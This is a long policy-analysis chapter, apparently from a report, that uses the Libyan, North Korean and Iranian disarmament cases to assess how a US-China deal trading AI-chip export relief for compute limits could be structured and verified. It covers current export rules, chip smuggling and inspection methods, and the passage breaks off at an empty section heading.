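The chapter mainly argues that Libya already feared the United States but lacked assurance that it would be safe if it gave up its weapons programme. American threats had been credible since the 1986 air strikes, yet Libya kept the programme for another 17 years, at first because Washington plainly wanted Gaddafi gone. In 2003 Gaddafi worried that admitting to the programme would give the Americans a case for war. He told his foreign minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

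British and American officials eased this worry by keeping what they knew private. After seizing the centrifuge parts in October, they privately showed Libya the evidence, and Libya let inspectors in within two weeks. In November they gave Libya a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of its programme, and at the next visit Libya admitted that it had wanted a bomb. Libya consistently confessed what the other side already knew, which suggests that good intelligence made the baseline declaration easier to obtain by removing much of the reason to lie.

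The Bush administration preferred to credit the Iraq war, and Vice President Dick Cheney stressed that Libya's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had offered to give up weapons in 1999 and had shown its centrifuges to visiting experts before the capture. After seeing the pictures of Saddam, Gaddafi tried to postpone the announcement, and Tony Blair had to reassure him by telephone. Libya also approached Britain before the invasion, but this is weaker evidence against Cheney than it seems, because by March 2003 anyone could see the invasion coming. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* puts the American force in the region at 250,000. Fear probably hastened Libya's decision, though without Blair's reassurance it might have prevented the announcement.

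Economic need explains what Libya wanted better than it explains when Libya gave way. Its oil industry relied on American technology, and in 1999 the head of the national oil company said his staff had been searching junkyards for parts. But Libya's oil revenue then roughly doubled, from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003, so Libya gave way as the economic pressure was easing. Jentleson and Whytock argue that it did so because officials who wanted foreign investment had won an argument inside the regime in 1998, and because only the United States could supply the technology they needed.

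The state of Libya's nuclear programme is another possible explanation. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that the programme failed "over and over again" for three decades. She argues that personal dictatorships in weak states lack the institutions to manage such a project. *They Will Laugh at Us* objects that Gaddafi did not regard the programme as junk, since Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant as late as 2001 or 2002. Braut-Hegghammer's interviews partly support this. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she reports that Gaddafi's son Saif and the programme's director both thought Libya had been five years from a weapon, an estimate she calls unrealistic.

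These findings are compatible. The weakness of the programme explains Libya's fast schedule fairly well, because the speed of removal depended on what Libya actually had. It explains the decision to disarm less well, since that depended on what Gaddafi believed he was giving up.

### Why North Korea did not

Lawrence, in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), sorts the standard explanations of the Agreed Framework's failure into two groups. The first is that North Korea always planned to cheat. The second is that both sides cheated, the United States by delivering late. If the first is right, no order of steps would have disarmed North Korea, but if the second is right, the same order might have worked with punctual deliveries.

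Hecker thinks both camps overlook how North Korea behaved. In *Hinge Points* (2023), Hecker and Serbin argue that it pursued diplomacy and the bomb at the same time, favouring one or the other as its prospects changed. Washington insisted that it choose one, and at a series of "hinge points" American leaders abandoned limits on the programme without considering what North Korea would build without them. Hecker roughly estimates that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020.

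One hinge point was the "Leap Day" deal of February 2012. North Korea would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium at Yongbyon, readmit inspectors and suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests, and the United States would send food aid. The two governments signed no common text and announced the deal separately. They disagreed about whether the missile moratorium covered satellite launches, with the United States believing it did. When North Korea launched a satellite that April, the Obama administration abandoned the deal. North Korea tested another nuclear device in February 2013 and restarted its reactor in August. In January 2015 it offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States and South Korea suspended their joint exercises. The White House refused immediately, and North Korea later carried out three more nuclear tests.

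Hecker makes a strong case that leaving each set of limits was harmful, but a weaker one that staying would have led to disarmament, which he doesn't quite claim. By his own account, all three Kims believed they could not give up nuclear weapons until they reached a satisfactory accommodation with Washington, and North Korea sometimes sped up its weapons work before diplomacy had time to succeed. During the 1994 freeze it continued research on bomb design, maintained a test site, and sold Libya uranium hexafluoride for its centrifuges. Better American decisions would plausibly have left North Korea with a smaller arsenal, but it is much less certain that they would have left it with no weapons at all.

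Hecker and Serbin also offer an explanation for the 2008 breakdown that is unrelated to the order of steps. Kim Jong Il had a stroke that August. They infer that his government feared outsiders would exploit its weakness, and so decided to press ahead with the nuclear programme while it arranged the succession. In February 2009 North Korean officials told a visiting Stanford delegation that disablement would stop and that a space launch was coming. The Security Council did not condemn the launch until April, so its statement cannot have been the original cause of the breakdown. The effect of the stroke is hard to separate from that of the dispute over the terrorism list, which also reached a crisis in August 2008.

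Lawrence gives the order a larger role. North Korea asked for light-water reactors even though fossil-fuel plants would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its grid. It knew it could not fuel or run the reactors without foreign help. Lawrence concludes that both governments wanted this dependence, and Gallucci told him that the project was meant to "hardwire us all in". Lawrence explains in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the reactors' heavy upfront investment and long construction time would have tied the two sides together for years. But Americans saw the reactors as a bribe and were reluctant to pay for them. Lawrence says North Korea began enriching uranium in secret when the project fell behind. If so, the delay did real damage, but the enrichment programme may have begun before then.

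### States that would have disarmed anyway

Going first may have worked in Libya mainly because Libya was willing to do it. Suppose that 20 of 100 states with weapons programmes have decided to disarm, that the other 80 intend to keep a hidden option, and that the order of steps changes nobody's mind. If a negotiator offers all 100 a deal that requires them to disarm first, the 20 accept, while the 80 hold out for phased deals and later cheat. Disarming first then succeeds every time and phased exchange always fails, even though the order had no effect on the outcomes. Negotiators who wait for a state to make a "strategic decision" to disarm before dealing with it would select for willing governments in much the same way.

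Historians count a phased deal that breaks down as a failure, because it leaves a signed agreement and a date of collapse, but they don't count a state's refusal to disarm first, because it leaves no agreement. Including the demands of 2003 and 2019 would make the record of front-loading look much worse.

How advanced a nuclear programme is affects both the chance of a deal and its terms. Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), model when a state will agree to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. They predict deals early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success, but not in between, and they find support for this in the historical record. Late deals have to be more generous, and they are backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one. Libya's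 deal fits the early type, and North Korea's 1994 deal fits the late type. A government that is close to a bomb can demand concessions just for a freeze, so North Korea's stronger position partly explains the phased order.

The outcomes of earlier cases also affect later ones. A paper from the Dutch research centre HCSS (2025) compares Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran and concludes that the present system rewards states that build weapons and endangers those that comply. Kelly (2025), in *My latest for Foreign Policy un-paywalled*, goes further and argues that after the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, North Korea will never disarm. Hecker and Serbin warn against such certainty and doubt that Kim Jong Un himself knows whether he will. Even so, any leader who considers disarming first today knows what happened to Gaddafi, who had no such example in 2003.

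### Iran as an outside test

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers required Iran to make verified cuts to its nuclear programme, which was far more advanced than Libya's, before it received the main sanctions relief. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that the work was complete, and the main American, European and UN sanctions relief took effect the same day.

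Front-loading therefore does not require a weak programme. Iran gave up only part of what it had, which probably helped. It kept about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium and stored the surplus under IAEA seal. Relief depended on a report by inspectors about a list of tasks settled in advance, which also helped because neither government had to take the other's word that the work was done. In 2008, by contrast, Washington and Pyongyang argued for months about what would count as a completed declaration.

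The order did nothing to keep the United States in the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. European governments stayed in, but many of their companies left Iran to avoid American penalties. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in stages. Its stored centrifuges gave it a way to retaliate, but that prospect had not stopped the United States from leaving.

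The deal was better protected against a breach by Iran. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. That was more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and three months after the air strikes. A fast procedure shortens the response lag only if governments are willing to use it. Washington had no such procedure to offer at Hanoi.

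### Narrower lessons, with their counterexamples

Phased exchange can stop work at a known facility for as long as both sides keep up the exchange, even if disarmament never follows. North Korea stopped work on its two larger reactors in 1994 and never finished them. The strongest counterexample is its uranium programme, which it developed during both freezes. By the end of 2020, North Korea had an estimated 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about a dozen bombs at most. The rest of its roughly 45 bombs' worth of material was enriched uranium.

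The main relief should depend on a finding by inspectors, under a test the parties agree on beforehand. Iran's first exchange worked this way, and the lack of such a test helped to cause the collapse of the Six-Party Talks. Libya's nuclear disarmament lasted even though Washington lifted most sanctions on its own judgement, without a published test. But American and British intelligence already knew a great deal about the nuclear programme. Libya also hid chemical weapons, which shows what can happen where outsiders know less.

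A state that disarms early is safer if the other side has its own reasons to keep sanctions relief in place. Trade with Libya suited American oil companies, and it continued after Libya had nothing left to threaten with. Such reasons did not stop the United States from withdrawing from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Washington had given up little by lifting sanctions, and Boeing had large orders from Iranian airlines, but the president objected to the deal itself.

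Written assurances did not fill this gap. In their letter of June 2006, Britain and Libya promised not to use force against each other's territorial integrity or political independence, a broader promise than the pledge on chemical and biological attack. Britain joined the bombing of Libya five years later, though with the Security Council's authorisation. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, none of President Obama's senior advisers appears to have raised the 2003 bargain during the crucial debate on intervention.

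A completed exchange on a smaller issue can also prepare the way for a larger one, as the handover of the Lockerbie suspects did for Libya. The Agreed Framework counts against this, because eight years of exchanging oil for a freeze left the two sides with less trust than they began with. One difference is that the Lockerbie handover was completed, and each side could then see that the other had done what it promised. The oil deliveries and the freeze had to continue until the first reactor was running, so neither government was ever able to say that the other had finished.

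## What a chip deal would exchange: what can be withdrawn and what can be checked

Like the exchange of oil for a freeze, a chip deal would require each side to keep providing most of what it gave. The deal's survival would depend heavily on how much of the relief would stop if Washington withdrew it, and on how long a Chinese breach could go unanswered. Both vary widely with the kinds of relief and limit involved. Existing US rules already cover most of the items Washington could offer.

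### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It now licenses some sales case by case, mainly sales of the H200, which is older than Nvidia's leading chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, it approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The companies had asked for 3.4 million.

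Few of these chips seem to have arrived quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the licence records contain the words "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese policy was part of the reason. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Beijing issued its own import licences, and most of each company's US-approved allotment had to stay outside the mainland.

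Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter, but the company stopped shipping the licensed chips in November, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market. Washington's permission was not enough to deliver the relief, as with the frozen accounts in Macau.

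A much stricter rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written for BIS took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers rented compute, resale through third countries, and factories that make chips to Chinese designs.

Under the part on rented compute, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will supply significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold for significant compute at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them, in one building or across linked data centres. Centres that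 were already supplying more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, unless the buyer is an American company. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, justifies this on the grounds that buyers in these countries are more likely than most to divert chips. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, already had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they had grounds to think otherwise. The new rule leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

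Under the rule, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

### What China would keep if relief stopped

| Form of relief | How Washington could stop it | What China would keep | Revocable share |
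|---|---|---|---|
| One large delivery of chips | It could not | All the chips, as they age | Close to zero |
| Steady licensed sales | Suspend the licences | Chips delivered so far | Medium |
| Rented compute | Order providers to cut off customers | Models already trained | High |
| Foundry access | Block the next batches | Finished chips and the designs | Medium |
| Chipmaking tools and know-how | Block new machines, parts and servicing | Installed machines and trained engineers | Low |

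Delivered chips wear out slowly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about 450 replacements a year, so cutting off spares would achieve little. The chips lose value mainly because newer ones are better.

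The earlier model of keeping or breaking a deal can turn this ageing into a revocable share. Suppose that Washington licenses a constant supply, that old chips lose value as fast as new ones add it, and that each chip keeps a share g of its relative value from one quarter to the next. If the supply stops, China's stock shrinks gradually. Over time, the discounted loss is the same as if it had lost at once a share

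r = (1 − g)/(1 − δg).

With δ = 0.95, r is 0.64 if chips lose half their relative value every two years, and 0.47 if they lose half every four years. In the earlier example, with a response lag of four quarters, the deal needed an r of at least 0.49, so it would hold if chips lost value at the faster rate and narrowly fail at the slower one. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that rapid progress in chip design makes steady sales easier to use as leverage.

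Engineers have proposed ways to make delivered chips revocable too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists designs for chips that need a fresh digital licence from time to time and for chips with a remote kill switch. Such chips would be almost as easy to cut off as rented ones. But they would also give Washington power over data centres inside China, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a tool.

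A provider of rented compute can cut off a customer within hours. The November rule has already had effects beyond what it requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. However, ending a lease does not take back what the customer has already made, since a trained model is a set of files that a Chinese developer can copy to China.

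Renting also makes checking easier, because the provider knows how much capacity each customer has. These advantages for Washington are drawbacks for Beijing, which has been trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group. China may therefore place the least value on the kind of relief that best protects the United States.

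Chipmaking equipment is at the other extreme because its benefits are hard to withdraw. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and these machines can work for many years. If relief ended, suppliers could withhold parts and servicing, which would eventually reduce output, but China would keep the chips it had already made and the skills its engineers had learned. Unlike oil, the equipment also reduces the recipient's need for further relief.

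### What China could undo if relief stopped

Compute limits differ just as much in how long they take to reverse. The times below are rough estimates.

| Limit | Time to undo it | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs at working clusters | None, beyond starting a different program | A running reactor under inspection |
| Cluster switched off under observation | Hours to days | A frozen reactor |
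| Chips taken out of their servers and sealed in storage | Weeks to months | Disablement |
| Chips shipped abroad or destroyed | As long as replacing them takes | Libya's shipped-out centrifuges |

An idle cluster is easier to restart than the plants at Yongbyon were. It needs only power, cooling and someone to load the software. A major training run may take a few months, so China could benefit significantly from a breach before a quarterly inspection found it.

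Quick restarts also have an advantage, because they give Washington a strong reason to continue the relief. A switched-off cluster keeps M close to zero in the mirror condition, c ≤ q·w·δ^M.

Removing chips reverses both effects, but less completely than removing centrifuges did in Libya. Libya could not make its own centrifuges, but China has a chip industry, so the effect of removal lasts only until Chinese factories can replace the lost compute. None of these limits would take away the models China had already trained. Like the spent fuel that stayed at Yongbyon throughout the freeze, those models would still be available if the deal collapsed.

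### How China's own chips change the value of relief

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress stop smuggling and unlicensed remote access, and roll back the H200 licences. The last row of this table compares Chinese compute in the two scenarios, assuming American compute is the same in both.

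| | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lead, transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| US lead, strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Chinese compute, transactional relative to strict | 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 1.7 times |

If Chinese chip output grows slowly, the transactional path leaves China with more than three times as much compute in 2030 as the strict path does. About 70 per cent of its compute would then depend on American policy. If output grows fast, 40 per cent would. A withdrawal in 2030 would immediately remove less than either share, because chips already delivered would keep running.

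Relief would add about the same amount of compute in both 2030 cases, equal to 14 percentage points of the American total with weak growth and 13 with strong growth. Without relief, China would have 6 per cent of the American level with weak growth and 20 per cent with strong growth, so the addition is probably worth more to China if growth is weak. With a larger domestic supply, China would also give up more by accepting a limit, because more compute would have to stand idle. For both reasons, strong Chinese output would make the condition d ≤ r·v·δ^L harder to meet.

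This gives the United States a reason to trade relief early if it expects Chinese factories to do well, and gives China a reason to wait if it expects the same. China also knows more about its factories than the United States does, so the two sides may disagree about what the relief will be worth in 2030.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios. It argues that both approaches require the United States to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated remote access. Closing them matters for a deal because Washington can't withdraw chips it doesn't know it is supplying.

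The note also describes disagreement over how much a lead in compute matters. AI developers already use AI to help build their next models, and AI may one day do this work without people. Some expect the first developer to reach that point to gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, compute would resemble the Finnish islands in Fearon's example. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect the effects to be gradual.

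### How inspectors would check a limit

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that compute owners have described their declared uses accurately, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

Many of the methods go back to a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the run. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training to test the records. Authorities would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. In 2025 Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart collected up to a hundred possible measures for checking agreements on AI.

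The table below summarises the main methods. The response lags are inferences from how each method works, and they cover detection only.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration | What the owner admits to holding | Whatever the owner omits | Ready | Until another method exposes an error |
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Resale; Chinese output, unless China opens its books | Partly ready | Months |
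| Satellite images | Most data centres above 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Ready | Weeks to months |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Sites that resemble other industry | Needs utilities to cooperate | Weeks to months |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are in a known building | Other buildings; activity between visits | Ready, but labour-intensive | The gap between visits |
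| Short-notice chip returns | That the owner still has the chips | Where the chips normally run | Untried | Days after a request |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a connected chip is | Disconnected chips; what any chip is doing | About a year away | Minutes to days |
| Technical checks on use | What a known cluster computed | Hidden clusters | Needs much more research | Days to weeks, once working |
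| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Secrets that a small, loyal group keeps | Ready, but unreliable | Unpredictable |

A baseline declaration would list every data centre above an agreed size, with the number and type of chips in each. It would be hard to take back, since the United States would still know the locations if the deal collapsed. Production and sales records provide the main independent check on the declared number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

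Future chips should be easier to track because so few companies can make the parts. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory and processor. But these companies' records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips if its own factories expand. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese chip plants as well as data centres, so faster growth in Chinese output would make an equally reliable check more intrusive.

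Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, fits into roughly 2,000 square metres and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that reads satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the difference in cooling equipment explains the result.

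Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most offices, data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Inspectors could use a record of a 10-megawatt load to decide where to look, but they would still need to visit the site to confirm that it was a data centre.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Counting servers would not expose such replicas,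 so inspectors need to test that the machines work.

Fixed cameras can cover the time between visits, as IAEA cameras do in nuclear plants. A newer risk is that the operator could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that film each other, unscripted requests to staff, and laser sensors that detect movement independently.

They also describe a test in which the inspecting authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that at least one of n requests picks a missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Sixty requests give a 95 per cent chance of detection when 5 per cent of the chips are missing, but only 45 per cent when 1 per cent are missing. The number of requests needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, so the method takes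 little effort even for large stocks.

Avellar and Grunewald designed these requests to catch chips that had left countries such as Singapore or Malaysia. They would be less useful for checking a limit inside China, since an owner could bring a chip from an undeclared Chinese site within two days. Meeting a request would mainly show that the owner had not sold the chip.

Location checks are better suited to this problem. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the signing chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of the check for its Blackwell chips. An owner can evade the check by taking over a landmark server or tampering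 with the network. Inspectors also learn nothing from it about a chip that is in a warehouse or disconnected. Even so, if a declared chip stops replying, inspectors have an early reason to visit.

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is doing, which matters for any deal that limits training but allows other uses. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they run.
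- Devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips.
- Power meters and similar sensors could estimate how much work a cluster did, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared total.

The last two could work with chips already installed, which matters because replacing every chip would be slow and expensive. A 2026 paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describes an extension of the network approach that records a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of use. Inspectors would still have to work out whether that evidence matched a permitted task. Each government would also want assurance that the other could not use the equipment to steal its models.

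Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round both the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that on-site inspectors with simple tools could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a declared data centre where inspectors can question staff and see the equipment, but much less so for a site they do not know about.

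### Smuggled chips and undeclared sites

During both North Korean freezes, inspectors watched Yongbyon while North Korea developed uranium enrichment elsewhere. In a chip deal, the equivalent would be an undeclared data centre, most likely using smuggled chips or Chinese chips missing from the production records.

The evidence that smuggling is substantial is good, but the evidence of its exact scale is much weaker. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about a kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million chips, or fewer if many were newer models that use more power. One of their public indicators is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of this mismatch is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The figures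 also include ordinary servers. The average price of servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia is stronger evidence, because at roughly $350,000 to $450,000 each, it is hard to explain without AI chips.

How dangerous a hidden cluster would be depends on the limit set on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban runs above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, a hidden cluster would reach those limits in the following times.

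| Hidden cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 chips, near the threshold in the November rule | 5 weeks | 1 year | A century |
| 10,000 chips, near the limit of satellite detection | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | About 10 months |

A limit of 10^24 would be almost impossible to enforce because a hidden cluster too small for satellites to find could break it within a week or two. A limit of 10^27 would give inspectors much more time, since China would need to hide about 100,000 chips and their 100-megawatt power supply to break it within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult to conceal but do not rule it out. They also warn that better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so negotiators would have to lower the limit over time, and smaller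 hidden clusters could then break it.

The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. It later began to judge each country as a whole, using information from many sources. For chips, that would mean comparing the declaration with customs data, power use, company accounts and intelligence, and treating unexplained differences as grounds for a visit.

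Libya tended to admit what the other side already knew, which suggests another way to get an honest declaration. Chinese owners of smuggled chips would have strong reasons not to declare them, because doing so would expose their suppliers and might lead to American penalties. Washington could offer an amnesty for chips that China declares by a fixed date, and privately show China some of the evidence of smuggling beforehand. The amnesty would reward past smuggling, but it would bring the chips under inspection.

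Hidden chips lose value as they age, which helps inspectors, whereas a hidden enrichment plant produces uranium that accumulates and keeps its value. If inspectors could track all new chip production, including China's, a hidden stock could not grow. With chips losing half their value relative to new ones every two years, a million hidden chips would be worth only about 250,000 new ones after four years. But China would keep any models it had trained on them in the meantime, so a search for undeclared sites would be most valuable at the very beginning of the deal.

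## Chip relief before any compute limits

Washington has already eased its chip controls twice without asking China to limit its compute. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier US rules, and then the much stronger H200. These decisions are the closest thing to a test of giving relief first, since the older cases provide little evidence about that order.

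### The case for moving first

American officials have mostly defended chip relief by arguing that it would keep China dependent on American technology. They say that if Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia chips, switching later will be expensive, and Chinese chipmakers will lose the revenue and customer feedback they need to improve. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Gordon reported in *U.S.-China chip war* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that the Chinese company Huawei would otherwise set the standard in other countries.

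Nvidia made the same case under Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026. Huang argued that the controls had mainly helped Chinese rivals, and he lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Nvidia also had a large commercial interest in the Chinese market, which Huang put at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift, a service that summarises earnings calls.

Chinese dependence on US chips would help a compute deal because China would lose more if relief stopped. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, doubts that Beijing would let that dependence develop. China's drive for its own chip industry is older than the US controls, and the government had already signalled that companies must keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips only to fill gaps.

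Another argument for trading relief early is that Chinese chips are improving. Huawei predicted that it would not match the H200 until late 2027. After that, permission to buy one would be worth much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, came close to this argument in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

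This argument is more convincing for one model of chip than for American chips in general. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that US companies would produce at least 20 times as much chip performance as Chinese ones in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026. While that gap lasts, Washington can offer a newer chip when an old one loses its appeal. Even the H200 was still in demand in late 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Both governments' restrictions inflate that price, but it doesn't suggest that Washington has to hurry.

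The goodwill argument, which comes from Osgood, is that a concession might persuade Beijing that the controls are not meant to hold China back forever, and so make it easier for Chinese officials to discuss limits. American officials have rarely made this argument about chips. But Phillips-Robins raised the possibility that President Trump wanted a broader rapprochement, and in June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions.

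The goodwill and dependence arguments undermine each other. If the US commerce secretary says on television that the aim is to get Chinese developers addicted, Beijing is unlikely to take the sale as a friendly gesture.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock. China was meanwhile withholding rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It supplies about 90 per cent of them. In July the US government said it would license H20 sales, as part of a truce in the trade war. Gordon thinks Chinese pressure probably contributed to this reversal. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

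Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. Officials warned companies doing government-related work against using Nvidia chips. After a White House adviser suggested that chips could carry location tracking to prevent smuggling, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 was a security risk. Their reaction suggests that verification would be difficult, since inspectors would want much the same technology.

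Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, predicted that Chinese companies would buy the H20 anyway because they needed it, but they bought little, at least at first. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 per cent of that would be $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Washington arranged to collect the fee as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and an American laboratory has to test them before they go to China. They would presumably incur a 25 per cent duty on entering the United States for testing, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

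The licensing rule followed in January. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. These conditions apply only to companies and do not require the Chinese government to do anything about the country's total compute.

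### Far more licences than deliveries

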